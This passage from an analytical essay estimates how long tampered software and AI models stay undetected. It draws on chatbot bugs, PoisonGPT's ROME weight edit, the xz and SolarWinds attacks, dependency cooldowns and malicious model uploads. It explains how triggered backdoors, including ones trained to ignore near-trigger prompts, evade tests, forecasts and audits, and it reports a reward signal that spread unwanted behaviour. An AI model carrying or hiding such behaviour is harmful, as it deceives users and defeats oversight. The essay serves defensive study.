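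The second change is a better stand-in for a compromise. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning so the model can use it later in the session. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later step. The model continued working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

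According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change got past checks including human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments happened to hide the bug inside the company. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, after 15 days. An hour of inactivity had acted as an unintended trigger. A tester who opens a session, asks a question and closes it will never set off such a bug, but a user can do so by taking an hour's break.

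The third change, on 16 April, told the model to keep its text short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but a wider set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Those four days make the method look faster than it is, because Anthropic was already investigating the earlier complaints. In September 2025 the company had said it had developed more sensitive evaluations, but six months later its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. The faults were of another kind, so this may not be a fair test of the new evaluations, but it suggests that a lack of effort is not the only reason such faults are hard to detect.

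A fault in OpenAI's models lasted for months because it was harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI found the increase while checking complaints from users that the model was overfamiliar, after a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. The increase did not look alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue it until a later model, GPT-5.4, mentioned the creatures even more often.

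The cause was a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but by then the habit had spread to responses without it. GPT-5.5 inherited the habit because its training began before anyone found the cause. A behaviour that an attacker planted through training data might also pass to later models. Counting a word across millions of answers is a very sensitive test, but it only works if someone thinks to check that word.

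| | Answers affected | Change | Fix | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt | replies on nearly every topic | 14 May 2025 | by 15 May | about a day |
| GPT-4o | ordinary conversations generally | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 days |
| Claude, stray characters | a small share | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
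| Claude, wrong servers | 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16 percent | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Goblins | a few metaphors | November 2025 or earlier | March 2026, in part | about 4 months |

The companies don't always say when they recognized a fault, but fixing it took a little longer than recognizing it. Faults generally lasted longer when they affected fewer answers or bothered people less. Grok's change was the only one that was tampering, and it was also the most conspicuous.

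### One false fact in PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of the French company Mithril Security showed how small an alteration to a model can be. They edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, a public model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

They used a published method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It adds a table of small numbers, built from two lists, to the weights of one layer. One list is a pattern to look for in the layer's input, and the other is what to add to the output when the pattern appears. Suppose the layer turns three numbers into two, the pattern is (1, 0, −1) and the addition is (2, 3). For the input (3, 1, 1), the match is 3 − 1 = 2, so the outputs rise by twice the addition, 4 and 6. For the input (2,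 5, 2), the match is 2 − 2 = 0, so the outputs stay the same. The pattern is chosen to match the subject of the fact, here the first man on the moon, and little else.

Huynh and Hardouin compared the edited model with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark (standard set of test questions) about hateful statements. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.1 percent. They conclude that a poisoned model could pass any threshold that the original passed.

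That is correct for ToxiGen, but ToxiGen has nothing to do with the moon, and they report no other benchmark. The result is therefore weak evidence about side effects on related facts, such as other questions about Gagarin. A test of general knowledge might have included the moon landing, and the edited model would have got that question wrong. In a set of 1,000 questions, one wrong answer lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points, and nobody would have noticed unless they compared the two models' answers question by question. This version of the argument is more worrying, and it does not depend on the choice of benchmark.

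The demonstration also doesn't show how long the edit would have escaped users. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security publicly admitted what the model was. The page carried a notice that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, according to the AI Incident Database, though the page did not mention the false fact. Mithril Security was preparing to launch a product to certify where models came from, so it had a commercial reason to present the danger as large.

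The false fact was visible to anyone who asked the question. But Gagarin was the first human in space, so a small model might easily make the same mistake without any tampering. A student who spotted it would probably have corrected the model and moved on.

### Why a test of 1,000 prompts misses a rare fault

Suppose that a model misbehaves on 1 in 100,000 prompts and a tester tries 1,000 prompts chosen at random. The chance that a single prompt shows nothing is 0.99999. The chance that all 1,000 show nothing is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.990. That leaves a chance of about 1 percent that the tester sees the fault even once. In general, for a fault with rate p and a test of n prompts, the chance is

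1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Prompts in the test | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 percent |
| 10,000 | 9.5 percent |
| 100,000 | 63.2 percent |
| 300,000 | 95.0 percent |

If a fault appears on average once in 100,000 prompts, a test of 100,000 prompts will miss it more than a third of the time. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault, testers need about three times as many prompts as the average gap between its appearances.

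A tester who looks only at the score can also miss a fault that the test triggers. One wrong answer in 1,000 lowers the score by 0.1 points. If the model normally gets 80 percent of such questions right, the choice of questions alone makes the score vary by about 1.3 points either way, so a 0.1-point drop would go unnoticed.

Claude's first bug affected a much larger share of requests, but a test score would have diluted it in the same way. With 0.8 percent of requests going to the wrong servers, a test of 1,000 prompts sent the same way as users' requests would have included eight misrouted ones on average, and the chance of including none is about 1 in 3,000. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were. If they failed 20 percentage points more often, the overall score would have dropped by 0.16 points, again far too little to notice. By contrast, a handful of unrelated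 questions would probably have been enough to reveal Grok's altered prompt.

The calculation assumes that test prompts resemble the prompts on which the model misbehaves. If the trigger is a string of nonsense words, random prompts will almost never contain it, and using more of them hardly helps. A tester then needs one of the methods for finding triggers. The statistical tests on hosted models help only if the planted change also changed some answers to ordinary prompts.

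### What people make of an odd answer

In the accidents, users could tell the company that something was wrong but seldom what it was. Most odd answers reveal even less. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, reports that Grok gave some users gibberish in August 2026 and that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug. Gizmodo notes that the news site TechCrunch tried and failed to reproduce the fault. A bug is very likely the right explanation, but people would also suspect a bug first if the cause were tampering.

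Users of a hosted model complain to the same company, which can compare their reports and check what it changed that week. People who download a model run separate copies, often compressed by different publishers and with different settings. If one of them gets a strange answer and another doesn't, both will probably blame the compression. They may also be new to the model, whereas the people who complained about GPT-4o and Claude had used those models for weeks and knew how they normally answered.

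All of this requires an answer that looks odd to the person reading it. A Thai greeting in an English reply looks odd, but website code with a missing security check does not, because the page still displays what the user asked for.

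## Whether the discoveries were luck

After Andres Freund found the xz backdoor, many people concluded that the world had been lucky. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a study of the attack, describes the discovery as "aided by a stroke of luck". Whether this implies that the next backdoor of this kind may well go unnoticed depends on what "luck" means.

### Three meanings of luck

A discovery can be called lucky because the finder wasn't looking for an attack, because a more careful attacker would have left no signal, or because nobody else would have found the compromise soon. It can be lucky in one of these senses and not in the others. For example, a passer-by who smells smoke isn't looking for a fire, but on a busy street someone else would soon have smelled it too.

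| | Finder wasn't looking for an attack | Attacker's mistake caused the signal | Nobody else would have found it soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | no, though FireEye wasn't looking for a tampered update | not clearly | probably true |
| xz utils | yes | yes | unclear |
| event-stream | yes | yes | doubtful |
| Codecov | no | no | probably true |

FireEye's alert about a second phone was a security control working as intended, and a Codecov customer compared hashes, a check meant to catch altered files. Neither attack involved an obvious mistake. The Codecov attacker could not change the hashes on GitHub, and the SolarWinds attackers needed some way past FireEye's second login step.

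Freund's discovery was accidental in the first two senses. In a comment under *A backdoor in xz* (2024), on the Linux news site LWN, he explained that he noticed the busy ssh server because he was running small speed tests and wanted the machine quiet so that other programs wouldn't distort them. His profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, pointed to liblzma but could not identify the function. He then remembered an odd memory error from his automated tests of the Postgres database a few weeks earlier. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences."

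The attacker had also deliberately removed one of the ways to find the backdoor. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that in June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen contributed patches that used ifunc, a feature for choosing between versions of a function when a program starts. A month later the attacker's main account, Jia Tan, switched ifunc off in the builds of xz tested by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs random input to make them fail. The backdoor used ifunc the following year, when OSS-Fuzz was no longer testing it.

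In the third sense, the deliberate discoveries look luckier, because they seem harder to repeat. Nothing suggests that another Codecov customer would have made the check the same week if the one who did had skipped it. Three organisations had noticed the SolarWinds attackers before FireEye did, but none of them worked out in the following months that the update was the cause.

In the event-stream case, several people replied to Seric's report, *Deprecation warning at start*, to confirm the warning, so someone would have reported it without him. FallingSnow was harder to replace, since the warning was public for 22 days before anyone traced it to its source. For xz, other users had reported memory errors, but the attacker was already fixing those. Freund is the only person known to have traced the slow logins.

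### Can defence rest on luck?

Schneier (2024), in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, argues that it cannot. He thinks that without Freund the backdoor would probably have ended up on every computer and server on the internet. In a similar warning, an article in Just Security, an online journal on security and law, calls reliance on luck unsustainable. The argument has three premises:

1. Only a coincidence exposed the xz backdoor.
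2. The next backdoor may not meet with such a coincidence.
3. Attackers are running, or will run, other operations as careful as this one.

If all three hold, some of those operations will succeed unless defenders have a more dependable way to find them.

The best reply is to the second premise. A coincidence that is unlikely for any one person can be likely for a large group. If each user of a tampered program has a 1 in 100,000 chance per week of noticing something odd and tracing it, the chance that at least one of 10,000 users does so within five weeks is about 39 percent. With 100,000 users, it is over 99 percent. Schneier himself says that xz is on hundreds of millions of computers.

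The first people to install a new version are also unusually good at noticing faults. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, the backdoored code had reached only some testing distributions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which takes new versions continuously. People who run such editions expect faults and often report them, and some, like Freund, are developers who measure things. A reader quoted on LWN said that one curious person who thinks something is weird can ruin an attacker's whole operation.

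The weak point in this reply is the 1 in 100,000, because the attacker has a lot of control over that number. The SolarWinds backdoor reached thousands of customers, including security companies, but did so little on most machines that nobody recognised it for months. If each person's chance of finding the tampering is 1 in 100 million per week, even a million users have only about a 5 percent chance of finding it in five weeks. Another LWN reader took the saying that many eyes make bugs shallow to mean that people find the cause quickly once somebody has spotted a problem, as they did with xz, not that anyone will spot the problem in the first place.

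Deliberate monitoring also depends partly on luck. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) staged seven attacks modelled on real ones, including one with a backdoored AI model, and kept 11 kinds of record. The most useful kind showed fewer than 40 percent of the attackers' steps. Combining two well-chosen kinds improved this by a factor of about 1.6. An organisation that happens to keep the wrong records can therefore monitor its systems and still miss most of an attack.

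The premise that other such operations exist is the hardest to check. Schneier says it "seems impossible" that xz was the only one. That is a reasonable guess, but he gives no second example.

### How fast people found other compromises

The four cases took between 34 and 296 days to detect, which is slow compared with other such compromises. William Woodruff, a security engineer, reviewed ten supply chain attacks in November 2025 and found that eight had windows of opportunity shorter than a week, according to insanitybit, a blogger who disagrees with his conclusions.

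Dreizler (2026), in *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?*, lists ten attacks from 2024 to 2026:

| Attack | Window of opportunity |
|---|---|
| TanStack | 30 minutes |
| LiteLLM | 40 minutes |
| chalk and debug | 2 hours |
| axios | 3 hours |
| Nx | 4 hours |
| tj-actions | 1 day |
| Shai-Hulud | 1 day |
| Shai-Hulud, second wave | 3 days |
| xz utils | 5 weeks |
| polyfill.io | 4 months |

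The LiteLLM figure is the company's own and is too low. Eight of the ten attacks in the second list again lasted less than a week, but at least four of them also appear in the first, so the second list is only partly independent confirmation.

According to *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, the attacker behind the compromise of polyfill.io, which supplied code to websites, bought the domain name and the project's GitHub organisation. The xz attacker also obtained control from the rightful owner, after a long campaign of pressure. In both of these slow cases, unlike most of the others, the attacker could therefore publish as the legitimate owner. The maintainer of axios, for example, had lost control of an account and had good reason to raise the alarm.

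Larger datasets show the same contrast between fast and slow discoveries. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than two and a half days.

The older *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) reports very different figures. Its malicious packages had been available for 209 days on average before a public report, with a median of 67 days. A few that lasted for years raised the average. The longest-lasting, at 1,216 days, was rpc-websocket, an abandoned npm package that an attacker had taken over.

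The 67-day and three-hour figures aren't directly comparable, because Santos-Grueiro studied popular packages that attackers had hijacked, while the older collection covers malicious packages more generally. Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages that fewer people use, often with names that resemble a well-known one. Removal did get faster, though. PyPI (2024) reviewed the reports that led it to remove a project that year, and the time that malware stayed online fell from months and days to hours and minutes.

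### How much automated scanning contributes

The published times usually run from release to removal and don't show who raised the first alarm, so nobody can divide the credit exactly between scanners and people. There is good evidence that scanners can keep up with a registry. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), researchers checked 91,949 PyPI packages in 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, or about one package in 1,000, with two false alarms a day for a person to dismiss. *IntelliRadar* (2024) describes a tool that collects published reports of malware. It recorded about 4,500 npm packages and 549 PyPI packages on the day they were released, in most cases too soon for many users to have run into trouble.

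People still helped detect the best-known compromises. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM. The Telnyx package, compromised in the same campaign, was online for 3 hours 42 minutes. The first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes, and reporters PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine 1 hour 57 minutes later. In both attacks, roughly half of the time the package was online came after the first report, and a faster scanner would not have shortened that half.

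PyPI handled 66 percent of its 2025 malware reports within four hours and 92 percent within a day (PyPI, 2025). These times start when a report arrives, so they don't include how long the malware had already been online.

Scanners do well partly because most known malware acts immediately. Tan and colleagues examined a public collection of more than 16,000 malicious packages. Of those with a recorded trigger, 99.7 percent acted when a user downloaded or installed them. A scanner can look for code that runs at that moment, and a company can install the package in isolation and watch what it does. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) cautions that malware takes longer to discover when it doesn't run on installation, and that scanners detect only what somebody has written a rule for.

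SolarWinds and Codecov delivered their products directly to customers. No outside company was scanning each new Orion update the way several now scan each new npm package.

### Compromises that nobody has found

Every dataset of this kind contains only compromises that somebody discovered. Santos-Grueiro, for instance, included an attack only if an advisory or a public account named the malicious versions. This can greatly affect the figures. Suppose attackers compromise ten packages every year from 2022 onwards, and eight of each ten are discovered within a day and the other two after four years. A reviewer at the end of 2025 would know of 32 compromises, all discovered within a day, and might conclude that slow cases no longer happen. In 2026 the two slow cases from 2022 would be discovered, making that year look worse than 2025 even though the attacks and defences had not changed.

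In November 2024, three months after PyPI described its faster removals, someone discovered a package that stole access keys for Amazon's cloud service. *CHASE* (2026) reports that the package had been on PyPI since March 2021 and had 37,100 downloads.

A deliberate search gives some idea of what ordinary discovery misses. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) describes a scan of three registries that found 339 malicious packages nobody had reported. The registries confirmed and removed 278 of them. About a fifth of the malware had stayed in the registries for more than 400 days and had over 1,000 downloads. But the search relied on rules for recognising suspicious code, so it could find neglected malware more easily than well-hidden malware.

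The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. An attacker who waits, chooses a few victims and keeps the code inactive on all other machines will probably stay out of next year's tables, unlike one who steals passwords from every machine on the first day. The 99.7 percent figure could therefore be high because attackers rarely delay or because defenders rarely find the ones who do. The xz attacker began contributing small, harmless patches in late 2021, more than two years before the backdoor, and nearly stayed out of the tables.

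The tables would look the same whether there were no such compromises or fifty, so they neither support nor undermine Schneier's premise about other operations. They do show that the median of three hours describes the attacks that were easy to find.

### Waiting before installing

If people usually find malicious versions within days, users can protect themselves by waiting longer than that to install new versions. Programmers call this a dependency cooldown. The user sets a minimum age, and the package manager ignores younger versions. In an example from Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026), version 1.80.6 of a component is three weeks old, and version 1.80.8 appeared yesterday and is malicious. With a one-week cooldown, the package manager installs 1.80.6 instead of 1.80.8.

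Waiting before installing new releases works well on the wider record. Woodruff calculated that a seven-day wait would have stopped eight of the ten attacks he examined, and a 14-day wait would have stopped nine. In Santos-Grueiro's data, a strict one-day wait keeps out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a strict one-week wait keeps out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time.

Waiting a week before installing new versions would not have stopped any of the four compromises studied here. Even xz went unrecognised for almost five weeks. The wait would not have applied to the Codecov or tj-actions attacks, because the harmful code did not arrive as a new version in either case.

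Cooldowns have still spread quickly. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, and found that 135 had adopted its cooldown setting between July 2025 and April 2026, mostly with a seven-day delay. They did not measure whether the setting prevented any compromises. In July 2026 GitHub made a wait of at least three days the default, according to Willison (2026).

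One objection is that waiting delays security fixes, and attackers can exploit the unfixed holes in the meantime. Dependabot therefore skips the cooldown for security updates, and Willison, in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, advises paying close attention to security announcements. According to insanitybit, an attacker who controls a package could get around the cooldown by announcing a vulnerability in the old version, so that users hurry to install the malicious new one.

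*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises a more fundamental objection to waiting, which is that people who wait depend on others to install the new version, suffer the attack and sound the alarm. If everyone waited a week, the alarm might come a week later. insanitybit adds that the impressive figures come from a world in which most users update quickly, and that nobody knows how attackers would behave if users updated more slowly. Slower adoption might have delayed the discovery of the xz compromise.

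Scanners can detect a malicious release even if no user has installed it, so a cooldown can make a slow warning useful. In the March attack on LiteLLM, an automated verdict reached a public database two days after the release, which would have been soon enough to protect anyone who waited a week before installing it.

This reply is convincing for malware that a scanner can recognise, but not for xz, which was exposed only by running it. There the answer has to be that some people will always install new releases early. In February 2026 Datadog reported that half of the organisations it studied used at least one component within a day of its release. Developers who run testing editions choose to be early, and a cooldown for ordinary users doesn't stop them. But defaults are changing, and the objection will become stronger if the early group shrinks to people who do little testing and no measurement.

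The free-rider essay proposes an upload queue instead. The registry would hold every new release for some days before anyone could install it by default. During that time, scanners would examine it, volunteers would try it and the package's maintainers would receive a notice. Debian already does something similar, with a minimum wait of 2 to 10 days before a package moves into its testing edition. The notice would help against stolen credentials, since the real maintainer would see a release they hadn't made, but it would not have helped with xz, where the attacker was a maintainer.

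### Waiting before adopting a model

People could apply the same rule to models and ignore any less than a week or a month old. How much this would help depends on where the attacker has hidden the harm.

Waiting before downloading should help about as much with loading code as it does with packages. Scanners and researchers examine new uploads on Hugging Face, and a user who waited two weeks would have avoided the copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter and the six related repositories. The same wait would not have helped with the models that ReversingLabs found, which had been online for more than eight months.

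The wait also has to start from the latest change to any file, and the user then has to keep using exactly those files. A model repository can change in place, much like the movable labels in the tj-actions attack. Mir2k changed the chat templates of its models on 26 November 2026. If it uploaded the first model on 14 November, the earlier of the reported dates, a user who waited a week from the upload would have considered that model safe on the 21st, five days before the change.

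For tampered weights, the length of the wait matters less than what other people do with the model in the meantime. A version of xz that has been public for a month has run on many machines, any of which might have shown a symptom. A model that has been public for a month may have had 40 users, none of whom typed the trigger. If the trigger is rare enough, even thousands of users make little difference, because their machines show no symptom to trace. Waiting would still help against a planted behaviour that shows up in ordinary use. The flattering version of GPT-4o lasted five days, so anyone able to wait a week would have avoided it, although ChatGPT's users could not choose to wait.

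A minimum number of users would be a better rule than a minimum age, but attackers can fake the numbers that a hub displays, as they almost certainly did for the Privacy Filter copy.

An upload queue would at least give the hub time to examine a model before users could download it. The free-rider essay's author runs a small site where AI agents share written instructions, and plans for moderators and the agents' owners to review each upload. People can review instructions or a chat template by reading them, but for weights the hub would have to run tests such as Microsoft's search for triggers, which needs only the model's files. Such a search is most useful before anyone has adopted the model, and it would not depend on an early user being harmed first.

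## How long a compromised model could stay unnoticed

How long to wait before trusting a new model depends on how soon someone else would find a fault in it. There is no recorded figure for behaviour planted in a model's weights, because no documented attack of that kind has a known start and end. A rough estimate is still possible from three quantities, and even invented values are enough to see which of them matters most.

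### The estimate

The chance that someone discovers a compromise on a given day is roughly

d = N × s × t

Here N is the number of people who use the model that day, s is the chance that any one of them sees a signal, and t is the chance that someone who sees a signal traces it to its cause. The average wait is 1/d days, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to roll a six.

Suppose an altered model misbehaves openly and has 10,000 users a day. If 1 in 100 users sees something odd, and 1 in 1,000 of those users traces it to tampering, then 100 users a day see something odd and an average of 0.1 a day discover the tampering. The average wait for the first discovery is therefore 10 days.

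If the same model misbehaves only when a trigger appears, and each user has a 1 in a billion chance of typing it on a given day, the 10,000 users would set off the behaviour about once in 274 years. Only one in 1,000 of those occurrences would lead to a discovery, so the average wait would be 100 million days, or about 274,000 years. Even with 100 million users a day, discovery would take 27 years on average, so for practical purposes ordinary use never finds such a behaviour.

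The chance that a deliberate audit finds a compromise doesn't depend on how many people use the model. If an examiner audits the model once a year and has a 20 percent chance of finding the compromise each time, detection takes five years on average.

| Case | Users per day | Chance of meeting a signal | Chance of tracing it | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open misbehaviour | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 days |
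| Triggered behaviour | 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 100 million days |
| Triggered behaviour, very popular model | 100 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 days |
| Yearly audit | does not matter | 1 in 5 per audit | included | 5 years |

All the inputs are illustrative, and detection times vary widely around the averages. In the open case, half of the compromises would be detected within 7 days, but 1 in 20 would go undetected for more than 30. With yearly audits, a third would still be undetected after the first five.

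### Checking it against software

Evidence from software gives some support for including the number of users. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* found that malicious packages with more downloads tended to last fewer days, possibly because they had more users. Some attackers put their code into a new release of an old version of a package, which fewer people would install, possibly to stay unnoticed for longer.

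Wide use doesn't guarantee quick detection, though. In 2017, an altered version of CCleaner, a Windows maintenance program, went unnoticed for more than a month and was downloaded about 2.3 million times, according to *Backstabber's Knife Collection*. The malicious code targeted large technology and telecommunications companies, so most users had little to notice.

If the inputs for open misbehaviour had applied to SolarWinds' 18,000 customers, the average wait would have been under six days, but the actual dwell time was 296 days. Four organisations are known to have noticed something, and one of them traced it to the update, which is far better than 1 in 1,000. But signals were scarce, with four in about 270 days, or one for every 1.2 million days that a customer had the update available. The true rate of signals was probably somewhat higher, since some customers never installed the update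 and others may have seen things they never reported.

The daily chance of discovery also changed over time. The backdoor stayed dormant for its first two weeks on each machine, and Unit 42's count of requests to the attackers' domain rose until July and then declined. The chance jumped in December, once FireEye began investigating its own break-in. An average over the whole period therefore doesn't describe any single month very well.

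The formula also assumes that each investigator's chance of success is independent of the others'. Three failures in a row don't disprove this, since they would happen 42 percent of the time if each investigator had a 1 in 4 chance. But all three failed because each had only one odd server to go on. Another thousand customers would have added more investigators with the same limitation.

In the older package data from *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, malicious packages had a mean lifetime of 209 days but a median of only 67. If every package had the same constant daily chance of discovery, the median would be about 69 percent of the mean, or 145 days. Instead, people found many packages quickly, and a minority lasted very long. One of these, jeilyfish, stole login and encryption keys from Windows machines. It went unnoticed from 11 December 2018 until almost a year later, when its attacker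 published another package that depended on it. Someone reported both on 12 December 2019, and the registry deleted them.

Such a mixture would distort the figure for audits more than any other. A 20 percent success rate could mean that every backdoored model has a 1 in 5 chance of being caught at each audit, or that the examiner's method always works on one backdoored model in five and never on the rest. After ten audits, 11 percent of the backdoors would remain undetected in the first case and 80 percent in the second, where the average wait has no limit. The second case seems closer to the truth if the examiner repeats the same test, because the weights haven't changed since last year. The five-year figure is only reasonable if each audit uses a method that the earlier ones lacked.

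A trigger that is rare overall may be common among the people the attacker wants to harm. Suppose the trigger is the name of a company's product, and 50 of the 10,000 users work there and type it on half of all days. Together they would set off the planted behaviour 25 times a day, and if every faulty answer looked odd, the average wait for detection would be 40 days. If the fault were a missing security check, noticeable in only 1 answer in 100, the wait would be 4,000 days, or 11 years. Attackers have to worry about this if they use the backdoor often, but not if they type the trigger themselves, rarely and in private.

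### Ranges for four kinds of compromise

The documented times differ so much between kinds of compromise that a single range would be useless.

| Kind of compromise | Documented times | Likely range | What has no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful code in a model's files | one hour to about two years | hours to weeks if a scanner recognises it, otherwise months or years | code that waits for a particular input |
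| Genuine files swapped for altered ones | none for models; under a day and 60 days for software | days if somebody compares files regularly, no upper limit if nobody does | a swap of a well-known maker's weights |
| Altered open behaviour | about a day to four months | days to months with many users, years with few | altered models on a hub |
| Triggered behaviour | none | years, or until the model goes out of use | any real attack with known dates |

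The one-hour figure comes from Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in a separate process and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a connection. It flags a model only if the model does something harmful. In a scan of models uploaded in spring 2026, ModelShield found one on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell. The model had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times, and none of the site's scanners had caught it. Its page described about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes.

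Ali and Case kept ModelShield running until 19 August and found two more pieces of real malware, one within an hour of upload, when the model already had 126 downloads, and the other after three hours. ModelShield doesn't rely on users to find malware. It examines the median model in 12.3 seconds, and one copy can process nearly 4,900 models a day. But it can only detect code that acts while the tool is monitoring it. In a sample of 10,000 models, Ali and Case confirmed by hand that eight flagged by other scanners were malicious, and ModelShield had found five of them. They also acknowledge that it may miss code that waits for a specific input or a timer. So a scanner tends to find harmful code almost at once or not at all, and the code it misses can stay up for months, as it did in the two models that ReversingLabs reported.

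How long a swapped file goes unnoticed depends on how many people compare it with an independent record. If 10,000 people download a model each day and 1 in 100,000 of them makes the comparison, someone would notice after about 10 days, since a mismatch takes little work to trace. The swap at Codecov went unnoticed for 60 days, despite the large number of users. Where no independent record exists, no one can make the comparison, and the swap lasts until the altered model visibly misbehaves.

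The times for altered open behaviour come almost entirely from accidents in hosted chatbots with very large audiences, and they are measured to when the problem was fixed rather than when it was recognised. A model on a hub may have 40 users. With 40 users and the other inputs for open misbehaviour unchanged, the average wait is 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. That estimate is probably too high, since a small group may include developers who test models carefully.

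There is no record of how long triggered behaviour in a model goes unnoticed. Malicious software often checks for a condition before acting, as 41 percent of the packages in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* did. People could read those checks in the code, but they can't read them in a model's weights. A careful attack on the weights would therefore probably go unnoticed for longer than the nearly ten months that the SolarWinds compromise did.

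### Published forecasts

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long a backdoored model would escape notice. The closest work is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour in question. The highest probabilities found in a test grow predictably with the number of prompts, so a tester can extend the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

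As a made-up example, the worst prompt among 100 might produce the behaviour one time in a million, the worst among 1,000 one time in 100,000, and the worst among 10,000 one time in 10,000. If the trend continues, the worst among 10 million would produce it one time in ten. The tester would expect the behaviour to appear in use even if it never appeared in the test. Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry.

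With this method, a test of a million prompts could in principle support a forecast for a billion, which is the right scale. But it suits planted behaviours poorly, because it needs some prompts to be slightly more likely than others to bring the behaviour out. If an attacker trains the model to ignore prompts that nearly match the trigger, that variation disappears, and the test gives the same forecast as for a clean model. Cruder backdoors that respond to part of their trigger might leave enough variation, but Jones and colleagues did not set out to test this.

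The most pessimistic expert judgement comes from Zamir, who worked with Goldwasser on undetectable backdoors. IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* quotes him as saying they had shown that a backdoored model "could never be detected". For such a model, every audit has essentially no chance of success, and the five-year average wait becomes infinite. The proof doesn't cover today's large language models, but it does mean that no one can put an upper limit on the wait by assuming that detection methods will improve. Zamir also suggested that a customer might avoid the problem by outsourcing training in ways that don't require trusting a finished model.

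### Retirement and inheritance

Many compromised models would be retired before an audit revealed the problem. If a company replaces its model every 18 months and audits it once a year, each model gets one audit. If each audit has a 20 percent chance of finding a backdoor, four out of five compromised models would be retired with the backdoor undetected. A company that kept each model for three years and audited it three times would find about half of the backdoors.

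Retiring a compromised model ends the use of its backdoor but not always the harm. If the model left a security check out of a website's code, the flaw stays in the website afterward. The company also loses its reason to examine the model, and sometimes its ability to, since a customer who used a hosted model never had the weights. Archiving the model files would take some disk space but would let an examiner return to them when better methods exist.

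Altered model weights can spread through copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced models whose producers had openly removed the safety training and published the result on Hugging Face. These producers hid nothing, so the figures don't measure detection, only how altered weights spread. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 such models and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per model. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, more than nine per model.

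Deleting the original model therefore does little, because copies remain in other accounts, in other formats and on other sites such as Ollama. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found a similar problem in a malicious campaign that used modules for the Go programming language. Users could still download versions of the modules through a proxy, a server that keeps copies, long after the source repositories had disappeared from GitHub.

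The copying is also concentrated in a few accounts, which makes cleanup easier for a hub. Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so warning those three could cover more than half of the copies. One of them, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Copies that users had already downloaded cannot be recalled.

Whether a copy inherits a planted behaviour depends on how the copy was made. Compression is meant to preserve the model's answers, so it will probably preserve the bad ones too. Further training may weaken a backdoor, but the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* failed to remove one.

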